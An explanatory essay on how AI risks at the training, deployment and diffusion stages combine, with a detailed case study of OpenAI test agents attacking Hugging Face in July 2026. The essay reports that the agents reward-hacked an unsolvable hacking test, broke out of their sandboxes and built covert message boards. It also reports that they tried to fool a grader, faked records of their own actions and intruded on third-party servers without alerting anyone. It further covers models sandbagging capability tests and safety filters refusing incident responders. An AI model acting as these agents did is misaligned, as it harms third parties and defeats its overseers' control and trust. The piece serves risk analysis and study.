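# How training, deployment and diffusion risks from AI interact and coincide

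## The three stages and the ways their risks can combine

Risks from artificial intelligence (AI) can arise while a developer is building a model, when people begin to use it, or later, once a society depends on it. A failure at one stage can cause a failure at another. Several failures can also share a cause or coincide by chance, and people who planned for each one separately may be unable to deal with all of them at once.

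In *My model of how different AI risks fit together* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stephen Clare divides AI development into three stages (training, deployment and diffusion) and matches one family of risk to each.

In the training stage, developers make a model and test it internally before release. The typical risk at this stage is misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals or uses methods that its developers did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Researchers trained an AI player to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the player ignored it and went to the old spot. Both goals had earned the same reward during training, and the player had learned to go to the spot instead of to collect the coin.

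The deployment stage is the release of a model and its use by customers, staff or attackers. The typical risk here is misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A scammer who clones a woman's voice and rings her father to ask for money is misusing a voice generator that works as its makers intended. To prevent misuse, developers add safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, to stop a model from giving dangerous help.

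The diffusion stage is the spread of AI systems and capabilities through the economy, government and society. It brings systemic risk, which arises from how many AI systems, users and institutions depend on one another. Clare mentions the flash crashes of financial markets, in which automated trading systems react to one another and prices move far faster than human traders could have moved them. Every program in such a crash may be following its owner's instructions, so an inspector who examined them one by one might find nothing wrong. (The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently, as Bengio and colleagues point out, for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

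According to Clare, competitive pressure raises the risk at all three stages. A company that fears being second to market has a reason to cut testing short and to release a product before its filters are ready. Later, firms and armies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose ground to rivals that hand those decisions to faster machines. The one example he develops is Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which he says the company rushed out after seeing the excitement over OpenAI's ChatGPT, and which was sometimes funny and sometimes frightening. This is a single anecdote for a claim about a whole industry, although incidents at several developers in 2026 also bear on that claim.

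### Where the stages blur

Clare concedes that his model is too linear. Catastrophic misuse could come before catastrophic misalignment if systems too weak to be dangerous on their own are already useful to an attacker. Risks from different stages could also arrive at once. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy in places, because a misaligned system could cause harm in the same ways as a malicious person, such as by attacking digital infrastructure. Clare thinks these shortcomings are relatively minor, and they probably are for his purpose, since he wanted a framework that could include every major risk people have proposed and he knows of none that doesn't fit.

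Interactions between these risks matter to anyone who has to prepare for failures. Clare introduces misuse by asking the reader to assume that developers can train models which reliably do what people want, and introduces systemic risk by adding the assumption that defences against misuse hold. This shows clearly that solving one problem leaves the next unsolved. But it leaves out the case in which risks interact, where the earlier stage has failed and the later one has to cope with the result.

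It is also not always clear where training ends. Bengio and colleagues divide development into six steps, from collecting data to monitoring and updating a released system, and say that the steps often overlap. Developers alternate between further training and testing until a model meets their specifications, and many keep adjusting it after release. One product can therefore be in the training and deployment stages at the same time.

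Tests that a developer runs before release belong to the training stage. When the developer's own staff start using an unreleased model for real work, such as writing the company's software, that is deployment, even though no customer has used it. Bengio and colleagues also count a developer's own use of a system as deployment. They add that outsiders know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally, so if such a system goes wrong, the developer may be the only party able to notice.

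Testing can also do harm outside the laboratory. Many evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, now involve agents, AI models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. An agent with a network connection can act on other people's computers while its developer is still testing it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, started this way.

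### Four ways for risks to combine

Take two failures, A and B. If they have nothing to do with each other, the chance that both happen is the product of their separate chances:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If two failures are independent and each has a 10% chance of happening in a given year, both will happen in only 1% of years. A planner who also assumes that their harms add up can treat them as separate problems. This reasoning can go wrong in four ways.

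**One failure causes another.** An agent that learned in training to value speed above accuracy deletes a hospital group's appointment records to clear a backlog. Clinics that rely on those records then have to turn patients away.

This is a cascade, in which one failure causes the next. A makes B more likely by causing it. Preventing A prevents this instance of B, as does breaking the link between them, for example by keeping a backup copy of the records.

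**One cause can produce several failures.** A developer cuts a month of testing to keep a launch date. The released model invents results for work it has not done, and users can get past its filters by rephrasing a forbidden request.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose a developer rushes its testing in one year out of ten, and both faults occur in every rushed year and in no others. Each fault still has a 10% chance, but both occur together in 10% of years instead of the 1% expected if they were independent. Repairing the first fault does nothing about the second, since neither caused the other. To prevent both, the developer would have to change its testing schedule.

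**One failure weakens the defence against another.** Suppose a model learns to score low on tests of dangerous capabilities when a high score would lead to restrictions. Its developer sees the low scores and releases the model with light safeguards, and a criminal gets help that stronger safeguards would have blocked.

The first half of this example has some experimental support. Bengio and colleagues report that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on capability evaluations after being told that higher scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. The criminal is hypothetical. He would have made his attempt anyway, and only his chance of success changes. Links of this kind are easy to miss because the first failure does no visible damage and the test seems to have gone well.

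**Unrelated failures can need the same responders.** For example, a bad software update could take a popular AI service offline in the same week that fraudsters start a large campaign with an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter). The same few security engineers and officials would have to deal with both, so each problem would last longer than it would have alone.

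Here the chance of both failures may be exactly the product in the formula above, but together they cause more harm than the sum of what each would cause alone. This is because there is limited response capacity, meaning the people, tools, computing power and authority available to handle incidents at a given time.

Coincidences of this sort become more likely as incidents become more frequent. As an invented example, suppose that incidents arrive at random and each takes two weeks to clear up. At four incidents a year, a new one has about a 14% chance of arriving while another is still open. At 26 a year, the chance is about 63%. So a response team that has never handled two incidents at once may have learned little about how it would do in a busier year.

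"Compound event" is the broader term for any two or more failures that overlap in time and worsen each other's effects, whether or not one caused the other. A common-cause failure is often a compound event, and a cascade becomes one if the first failure is still going on when the second begins.

A real incident can involve several of these links. To separate them, an investigator has to do more than list what went wrong, and find out at which stage the trouble started, what connected it to another stage, who noticed it and what stopped it. It is hardest to establish whether the connection added to the harm the failures would have done separately, because that requires estimating what would have happened without it. Two failures can also do less harm together than apart, for example when an emergency repair after the first incident also shuts out a second attacker.

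### The vocabulary of disaster research

People who study earthquakes, floods and storms began to examine the interaction of hazards in the 1960s and 1970s, and they have a vocabulary for it, although they do not agree on it. Pescaroli and Alexander (2018), in *Understanding Compound, Interconnected, Interacting, and Cascading Risks*, tried to put four overlapping terms in order and warned against using them loosely. The same two researchers restated the definitions a year later, and the wording that follows is based on that restatement, Alexander and Pescaroli's *What are cascading disasters?* (2019):

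- Compound risks involve the interaction of different extreme events or of their drivers, such as storms and rising seas. They also include events that merely coincide, such as an earthquake during a spell of intense cold.
- Interacting risks involve environmental drivers with primary and secondary impacts, as when an earthquake sets off landslides.
- Interconnected risks involve the interaction of natural and human systems. During Hurricane Harvey in 2017, floodwater entered industrial sites in Texas and caused fires, explosions and toxic smoke.
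- Cascading impacts disrupt critical infrastructure and the organisations closely linked to it.

A single disaster may involve any or all of these. *Compound Risks and Sustainable Security* (Scanlan, 2020) describes a cyclone heading for the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh days after the first Covid-19 cases there. Scanlan thought the situation fitted both the compound and the interconnected definitions.

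*Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management* (Hochrainer-Stigler, Trogrlić Šakić and colleagues, 2023) offers a second scheme, which is closer to the four ways above. It distinguishes triggering, in which one hazard sets off another; amplification, in which one hazard changes the probability or size of another, as drought does for wildfires; and compound hazards, which occur in the same region or period and have a joint effect different from the sum of their separate effects.

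| How the risks combine | Nearest of the four disaster terms | Nearest relation between hazards |
|---|---|---|
| One failure causes another | Cascading, or interconnected where natural and human systems meet | Triggering |
| One shared cause produces several failures | Compound, through common drivers | Compound, from one primary event |
| One failure weakens the defence against another | No close match | Amplification |
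| Unrelated failures compete for responders | Compound, through coincidence in time | Compound, with independent hazards |

These terms fit AI risks only loosely. "Compound" covers both risks that share a cause and risks that coincide by chance, although the remedy for the first is to remove the cause and the remedy for the second is to keep spare response capacity. "Interacting" refers to physical processes in the environment and has no obvious counterpart in AI, unless a fault that passes from one model to another counts.

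The disaster literature offers useful examples as well as terms. Hochrainer-Stigler and colleagues describe the volcanic eruption near Tonga in January 2022, when several hazards became linked within days. The eruption triggered a tsunami. A tropical cyclone was passing through the region at the time, and its storm surges made the tsunami harder to detect, so one hazard weakened a defence against another even though the two were causally unrelated. The international relief effort then brought Covid-19 to the islands, which started a new cascade. A plan for any kind of emergency ought to allow for the possibility that the response will cause further harm in this way.

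The first event in a chain may also be a poor guide to the total harm. According to Alexander and Pescaroli, the shaking in Japan's March 2011 earthquake killed about 100 people, and the tsunami that followed killed at least 19,360. The nuclear accident at Fukushima added to the harm. They agree with an older argument in their field that a hazard only triggers a disaster and that vulnerability is the root cause. In their time, they argue, that vulnerability comes mainly from dependence on networks. If the same holds for AI, a small fault in a model could do great damage where many people rely on the model and have no alternative.

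*How hazard-related disruptions become system-wide crises* (Bahmani, 2026), a review of 43 cascading disasters between 1980 and 2025, provides some evidence for this. Severity depended less on the length of the chain than on which critical functions failed and how the disruption spread through the systems that relied on them. The review is a preprint that had not passed peer review, and a single person screened the studies. It also left out deliberate attacks and events that only coincided, so it has little bearing on misuse and none on unrelated failures that need the same responders at the same time.

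### Sorting by stage and sorting by cause

Clare was later one of the two lead writers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which Bengio and colleagues divide risks by cause of harm into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These categories resemble misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, but "malfunctions" is broader than misalignment because it also includes ordinary unreliability, such as made-up facts and faulty code. Bengio and colleagues say the categories can overlap and don't cover every risk.

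*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists several other ways to classify AI risks, including a division into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks and another into decisive and accumulative risks. It finds the choice of categories in this literature fairly subjective. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) groups risks by stage, as Clare does, but its stages are development, training and deployment, and it has no diffusion stage.

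Classifying risks by cause helps describe the opponent, if there is one. A fraudster will look for a way around each new filter, whereas faulty code stays the same until somebody repairs it. But this classification doesn't show when someone could have intervened, or who. Classifying by stage does, and it also shows that remedies are easier early on. Before release, the developer holds the only copies of the model and can retrain or withhold it. After release through a hosted service, the developer can still monitor how customers use the model and close their accounts. If it has published the weights, it cannot recall them. Once hospitals or banks depend on a system, switching it off also causes harm.

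A single event can also have several causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* discusses the 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. Engineers had disabled its emergency brake because they worried that the car would look too cautious beside its competitors. The crash was both an accident, because the engineers made a mistake, and a structural failure, because competition gave them a reason to make it. For prevention, the order of events is more useful than either label, because the brake was a separate safeguard and somebody could have refused to disable it whatever the competitors were doing.

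Loss of control is the clearest example of a single risk category that spans all three stages. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and they classify it as a malfunction. They name three conditions for it: the system must have sufficient capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must place it in an environment that gives it the opportunity. The first two come largely from training. The third depends on the access and permissions that a deployer grants and on how critical the surrounding systems are, which is partly a matter of diffusion. A developer could therefore reduce the danger without fixing the model's misalignment, and a company could increase it just by granting the model wide permissions.

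Classifying risks by stage also has a weakness, because it leaves out intent. A company whose servers are under attack cannot tell at first whether a criminal is directing an AI agent or the agent is acting in a way nobody intended. It needs to block the intruder either way. But it might next call the police in the first case and the agent's developer in the second, and it may have to choose before it knows which case it is facing.

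## How a training and testing failure at OpenAI became an attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, intruders moved through Hugging Face's production systems for three days. They turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Nobody at OpenAI had sent them there. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know at the time what its agents were doing.

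Two long accounts of the incident appeared on the same day in August 2026. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the trouble back to the spring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, produced the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events from July 7 to 13, so the account of the earlier months comes from OpenAI alone. METR relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the break-in.

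### From a missing file to a message board

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The models work as agents in sandboxes, computing environments that are supposed to be sealed off from one another and from the internet. Many tasks require extra software, so OpenAI ran an internal store of software packages on a product called Artifactory. Agents in many sandboxes shared this store and used the same login.

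On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it could not reach them. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store, but it left a file there. Four days later another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note in the store in case some other agent had it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. The shared login allowed them to write files, so they did not have to break into anything.

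By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly using information from the notes. Around this time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and going online. The channel stayed open while the research model that later led the attack went through training.

On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the store while taking ExploitGym, an 898-task test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to turn that weakness into a working attack. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called the flag.

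The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not explain this advice, but the traffic may have looked normal because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

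Late on July 4 the agents' activity overwhelmed the store and it went down. Responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken over the store. They built a new one, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the flaws they had found. But the incident managers did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant, so the repair addressed the server but not the agents' behaviour. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on July 8 (all times here are UTC).

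### Why unsolvable tasks encourage cheating

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the designer of the task did not intend. Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that a cheat gets past the grader with probability *q*. If both earn the same reward, training favours the cheat whenever

*q* > *p*

If nobody can solve the task honestly, *p* is zero, and any cheat that ever works is better than honest effort. A model learns little from such a task while every attempt fails, because there is no success to reinforce. Once a cheat succeeds, training can reinforce it.

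OpenAI found several training tasks that had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. One task asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post on a mock social network with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time, and was also rewarded.

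OpenAI reviewed its records and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the research model. In one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed systems they had no reason to access. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level in that run, but more serious violations, such as passing on data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. Most of the cheating was fairly mundane, such as looking up an answer on a public website. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

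METR had already concluded in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) that models knew users would not want this kind of cheating and cheated anyway.

The July tests did not train the agents, but the agents had many chances to act on this habit because many ExploitGym tasks had no honest solution. In OpenAI's own runs, 198 of the 898 tasks remain unsolved by any model, and METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

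Part of that gap may come from time, since agents that worked for longer were more likely to find the board, and an agent with an impossible task has no reason to finish early. Either way, the design of the test mattered. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called for ExploitGym to be retired immediately, arguing that having so many impossible tasks made it a cause of the incident in its own right.

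### The agents' campaign, July 8 to 13

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart, some of which could run for days. Roughly 1,200 of them found the new message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The other 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model customers also use, running without its usual filters.

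On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started the main board by asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted there. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, the agents had worked out within four hours how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could cheat on any task by producing the correct flag.

The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But because of the paper that describes ExploitGym, they expected a second check, in which a grader would read the record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. Although OpenAI had not included this check, hundreds of agents spent the next few days working on ways to fool the grader.

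Agents tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, to falsify the records of their own actions and to find out how the grader worked. This work was surprisingly organised. One agent, which had more of its computing budget left than the board's founder, took over the founder's notes and issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during the periods when it was active. Others set up mailboxes, rules for vetoing one another's actions and, after a case of mistaken identity, digital signatures.

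Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so recruiters looked for volunteers that had little budget left, or that had already seen their flag and expected to fail anyway. When one volunteer tried to put off its experiment, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds". The volunteer agreed, but METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

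Agents had faked output in at least 96 records, about 7% of those METR examined. All of these fakes were small, obvious tests. METR could not rule out subtler ones, partly because it had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material.

The interest in Hugging Face grew out of the same project. The board's founder had spotted a restricted dataset there that might contain useful records of similar tests, and asked whether anyone had a login. On July 10 an agent found 14 valid user logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on July 11 the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal information, including passwords for production systems. Hundreds of agents abandoned other work to join in. By about 4 p.m. they were running their own commands on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level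 access to several groups of servers.

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private data and credentials for several internal services. They altered one private repository and proposed a change to it that never reached production. Along the way, they broke into a test environment that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company, and used a leaked login at another firm, which OpenAI does not name.

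Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. The unexplained interruption may have partly served as a safeguard, since the damage might have been worse if the coordinators had kept running.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers to steal, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn about the grader. An automated reading of the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found an interest in the grader in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. METR did not have time to check these results in detail, and because most agents showed both interests, the figures don't show which was the main motive.

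The agents identified the attack as outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Another went ahead, reasoning that its task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same. One agent refused to take part. The agent that had found the logins vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but it found none that did so.

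### What each condition contributed

**Learned habits** gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. OpenAI also thinks training probably made an improvised message board a more obvious idea to them. The best evidence is that agents had a new board within a day of the restart, even though OpenAI had wiped the old one and repaired the known flaws.

METR's records, however, suggest that the agents more likely rediscovered the trick through persistent problem-solving than repeated one the model had learned. The agent that started the main board probed the store for seven hours before it thought of leaving messages there, and agents that came across the board reacted with surprise ("We've found other agents!"). Telling the two explanations apart would require training the same model with the channel closed and giving it the same tests. Nobody has reported doing so, and the terms of METR's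 investigation excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

**Shared credentials** mattered more in May and June than in July. They let agents write the first notes and later helped them gain administrator rights. Removing the credentials did not prevent the July board, because agents could leave messages using only the access they needed to install software. The more fundamental weakness was that thousands of supposedly isolated agents used the same store.

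OpenAI **left out some safeguards** deliberately, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do and filters that block hacking would have interfered. It had also focused its chain-of-thought monitoring more on agents that write code for its staff than on research. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the alert might not have prevented the breach, since staff had let the run continue after an alert on June 27.

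**Exposed third-party credentials** let the agents log in to Hugging Face. Some agents had tried to open their own accounts, and Hugging Face had rejected some of them as bots. The leaked credentials gave only ordinary user access, so to go further the agents had to exploit flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, which OpenAI could not have fixed.

**Hugging Face's role as a hub** made it a target. So much of the AI field keeps its data there that the agents guessed it might hold something relevant to their tests. An agent had searched it for the missing protein file in May for much the same reason. The harm could also have spread much further if the agents had tampered with something that thousands of developers download, though OpenAI describes no such tampering.

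### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the production harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and the production system prompt (its standing instructions).

If that is right, the habits from training were not enough by themselves to produce the attack, and the setting in which OpenAI ran the model mattered a great deal. Because the comparison concerned the harness and the instructions, not the filters, OpenAI might have been able to keep some of this protection during its tests without blocking the hacking it wanted to measure. However, the agents already had instructions to use only the intended weakness, and they worked hard to get round them.

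The evidence for this figure is limited, though. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and attributes the drop to ChatGPT's setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, its coding product, in another. It doesn't give the starting rate, the number of runs or the name of the model it tested. "Can drop" may also describe the best result rather than a typical one.

Even if each agent is unlikely to compromise infrastructure, the risk that at least one will can be high when there are many agents. If a developer runs 20,000 agents and one in 100 would compromise infrastructure, about 200 would do so. Cutting that rate a hundredfold would leave two on average, and if the agents acted independently, there would still be an 86% chance of at least one. The agents in this attack did not act independently, since one found the Hugging Face logins and hundreds benefited. If nearly all the agents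 had been unwilling to join in, though, that discovery might have gone no further.

### A cascade or an ordinary break-in?

A security engineer could describe all this without mentioning misalignment. Too many machines shared one flawed service, someone left passwords publicly accessible, and staff underestimated an alert. OpenAI says that groups of attacking agents do not change the basic principles of security, and much of its plan for fixing the problems relies on familiar measures such as stricter isolation and narrower access. A properly sealed sandbox would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face whatever they had learned in training.

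This explains well how the agents got in, but not why they tried to. Their motive, unlike an ordinary intruder's, came from OpenAI's own tests, and closing one hole on July 6 did not remove it. The attack can still be called a cascade even though better security would have stopped it, because any cascade stops if someone interrupts it in time.

"Across stages" is the more doubtful part of the claim. Nearly the whole chain belongs to the training stage, which includes internal testing. The research model never reached customers, and the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in the attack were running in tests. The failure harmed a company that much of the AI field depends on, without passing through the deployment stage. That dependence belongs to the diffusion stage, but the documented harm was mainly to that company and did not spread to the many others that rely on it.

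The link to the outside world added harm, because if the sandboxes had contained the agents, the main result would have been some misleading test scores. Nobody can say whether another attacker would have found Hugging Face's flaws and the leaked logins, but the damage of July 11 to 13 came from OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. These three were more likely to occur together than independent events would be, because impossible tasks kept agents working for longer, agents that worked for longer were more likely to find the message board, and the board drew them into the attack. Agents had already built message boards and reached the internet in both May and June. METR adds that agents at other companies have built improvised message boards too. Ajeya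 Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last, when giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

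## How the Hugging Face attack was investigated, and what slowed the response

OpenAI's agents took their last recorded action against Hugging Face at 14:14 UTC on July 13, 2026. By then Hugging Face's security team had cut off the agents' network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. For the next week, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack, and OpenAI did not know what the agents on its own machines had done.

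Most of what outsiders know about that week comes from the two companies. METR's review covered dates that OpenAI set, ending on July 13. Redwood Research confirms that the review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned repairs. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's lawyers.

### Two investigations of one attack

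Hugging Face found the break-in partly with AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model helps sort the company's security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The early signs were easy to miss. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, says in an article for the security training institute SANS that the agents' scouting appeared as a series of faint probes, each too minor to escalate.

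The agents' last action came about 58 hours after internal data first leaked from a Hugging Face server, and most of those hours fell on a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

The team closed the flaws, replaced credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. On July 16 it disclosed the attack publicly. It described the attacker as an autonomous system of agents that seemed to be built on a harness for security research, which was a good guess. It did not know which model the agents used, but thought it might be a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

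OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether the attack had affected any of OpenAI's data. Reuters reported, in a story The Straits Times published as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that the two companies first communicated about the hack on or around July 20. Both dates could be right if the July 17 enquiry was routine and Reuters' sources did not count it.

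OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 on July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged odd requests from accounts linked to the internal package store. The alert did not involve Hugging Face, but responders traced the requests to ExploitGym, the hacking test that had led to the July attack. Agents were now breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. At 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, and by 15:59 they controlled one of the machines running the store. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

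During the clean-up, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package store in its evidence. OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The next day, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

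Luck played a large part in the discovery. If the agents had been quieter on July 19, OpenAI might have kept testing them. Hugging Face had the address of OpenAI's store and might have found the source by itself, but an address in an attacker's records can belong to another victim, such as the Modal customer whose test environment the agents had taken over.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as May. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting that activity to the July attack. Even so, a warning in May would have given Hugging Face one company to contact in July.

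OpenAI stopped the tests faster than it stopped the models. It had blocked ExploitGym completely by July 20. Staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away its parameters. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and running the model and its derivatives. On July 29, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more little-used version. OpenAI could at least search for these copies because it held them itself.

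### Why the agents looked like a criminal's

Hugging Face could see commands, files and network connections, but not the agents' reasoning or the instructions OpenAI had given them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later technical account, which describes a standard sequence of looking around, setting up remote control, and then spreading to other systems. A thief's agent would probably have done the same, because these steps are useful whatever the intruder's goal.

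The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrongly assumed that people had started the attack. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reported on July 20 that he believed his team had caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop".

Some clues pointed to a test. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. The agents also left pieces of benchmark code on the machines they broke into. But a criminal might want test answers too, and the code confused the investigation. According to Lee, nobody could distinguish it from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence), so Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

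If Hugging Face had known the source of the attack, it would still have had to shut the agents out first, but the investigation would have been easier. OpenAI had the agents' own records, including their reasoning, while Hugging Face had to piece together about 17,600 actions from its logs and from files it recovered from the machine at Modal. Hugging Face could also have worked out which data to check first if it had known what the agents were after.

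The delay probably hurt OpenAI more. On July 13 the agents had stolen a signing key from the package store, which they could use to forge administrator passes. They left key material and forging code in the store. On July 19 agents running a different model found these and used them to become administrators again. If OpenAI had learned on July 13 what its agents were doing, it could have replaced the key and closed that route. This might not have kept everyone out, because other agents got in on July 19 through a flaw in the operating system. Still, the reuse of the stolen key material is fairly direct evidence that slow attribution added harm.

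A wrong guess about the source could have done a different kind of damage. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. For a week, only OpenAI could have ruled that out, and it did not know that it could. Schneier also asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under American computer-crime law. One reader replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the conduct looked more like recklessness. A criminal who had aimed the same agents at the same servers could not have used that defence.

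### Why the hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face wanted to use AI to read more than 17,000 recorded events. The team first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code in bulk.

The filters had a hard problem. A filter that judges a request by its text can be thought of as updating the odds that the sender is an attacker:

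odds after reading = odds before reading × P(text | attacker) / P(text | responder)

A responder who pastes in an attacker's commands is submitting the attacker's own text, so the last fraction is close to 1 and reading the text barely changes the odds. The rest of the request can help a little, since "explain this" sounds safer than "improve this". But as Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, points out, a model that helps someone understand an attack could also help an attacker improve it.

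The provider can rely only on its prior belief about who sends such things and its view of which mistake is worse. If one sender in 100 is an attacker, and the provider considers helping one attacker as bad as turning away 200 responders, it should refuse everybody, even though 99 in 100 are honest.

The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic as saying on June 30 that it had deliberately set its cyber filters to catch some requests it knew were probably harmless. Developers were also under government pressure. Forlini reports that in June the Trump administration blocked distribution of two Anthropic models after hearing of a way round one model's cyber safeguards, and at first asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until it could offer assurances about its own safeguards. Hugging Face has not said whose models refused its requests, so nobody can tie the refusals to a particular filter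 or to this pressure.

The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released about a month earlier, and ran it on its own machines. Agents built on the model worked through the whole log, putting events in order, listing the credentials the intruders had touched and separating real damage from decoys. They also decoded most of the commands the attackers had split up and encrypted. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

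Filters meant to prevent misuse had therefore slowed the response to a misalignment failure. The filters had worked as designed, at least if their makers had set them to err on the side of refusal. But the attacking agents had run without such filters, so the filters slowed only the investigators.

### What the refusals cost

The delay is easy to exaggerate. Forlini's article and Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026) both credit GLM-5.2 with helping to detect the attack, but Hugging Face's own statement mentions the model only in connection with the log analysis, after the alerting system had raised the alarm. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, says that the change of model delayed the response, but neither it nor Hugging Face's statement says by how long.

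It is therefore unclear whether the refusals let the agents do anything more. They certainly made extra work for the team at a bad time, and may have delayed it in learning which data and credentials were affected. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so it was unusually well placed to switch to one it ran itself. A company without the hardware or skill to do that would have been worse off.

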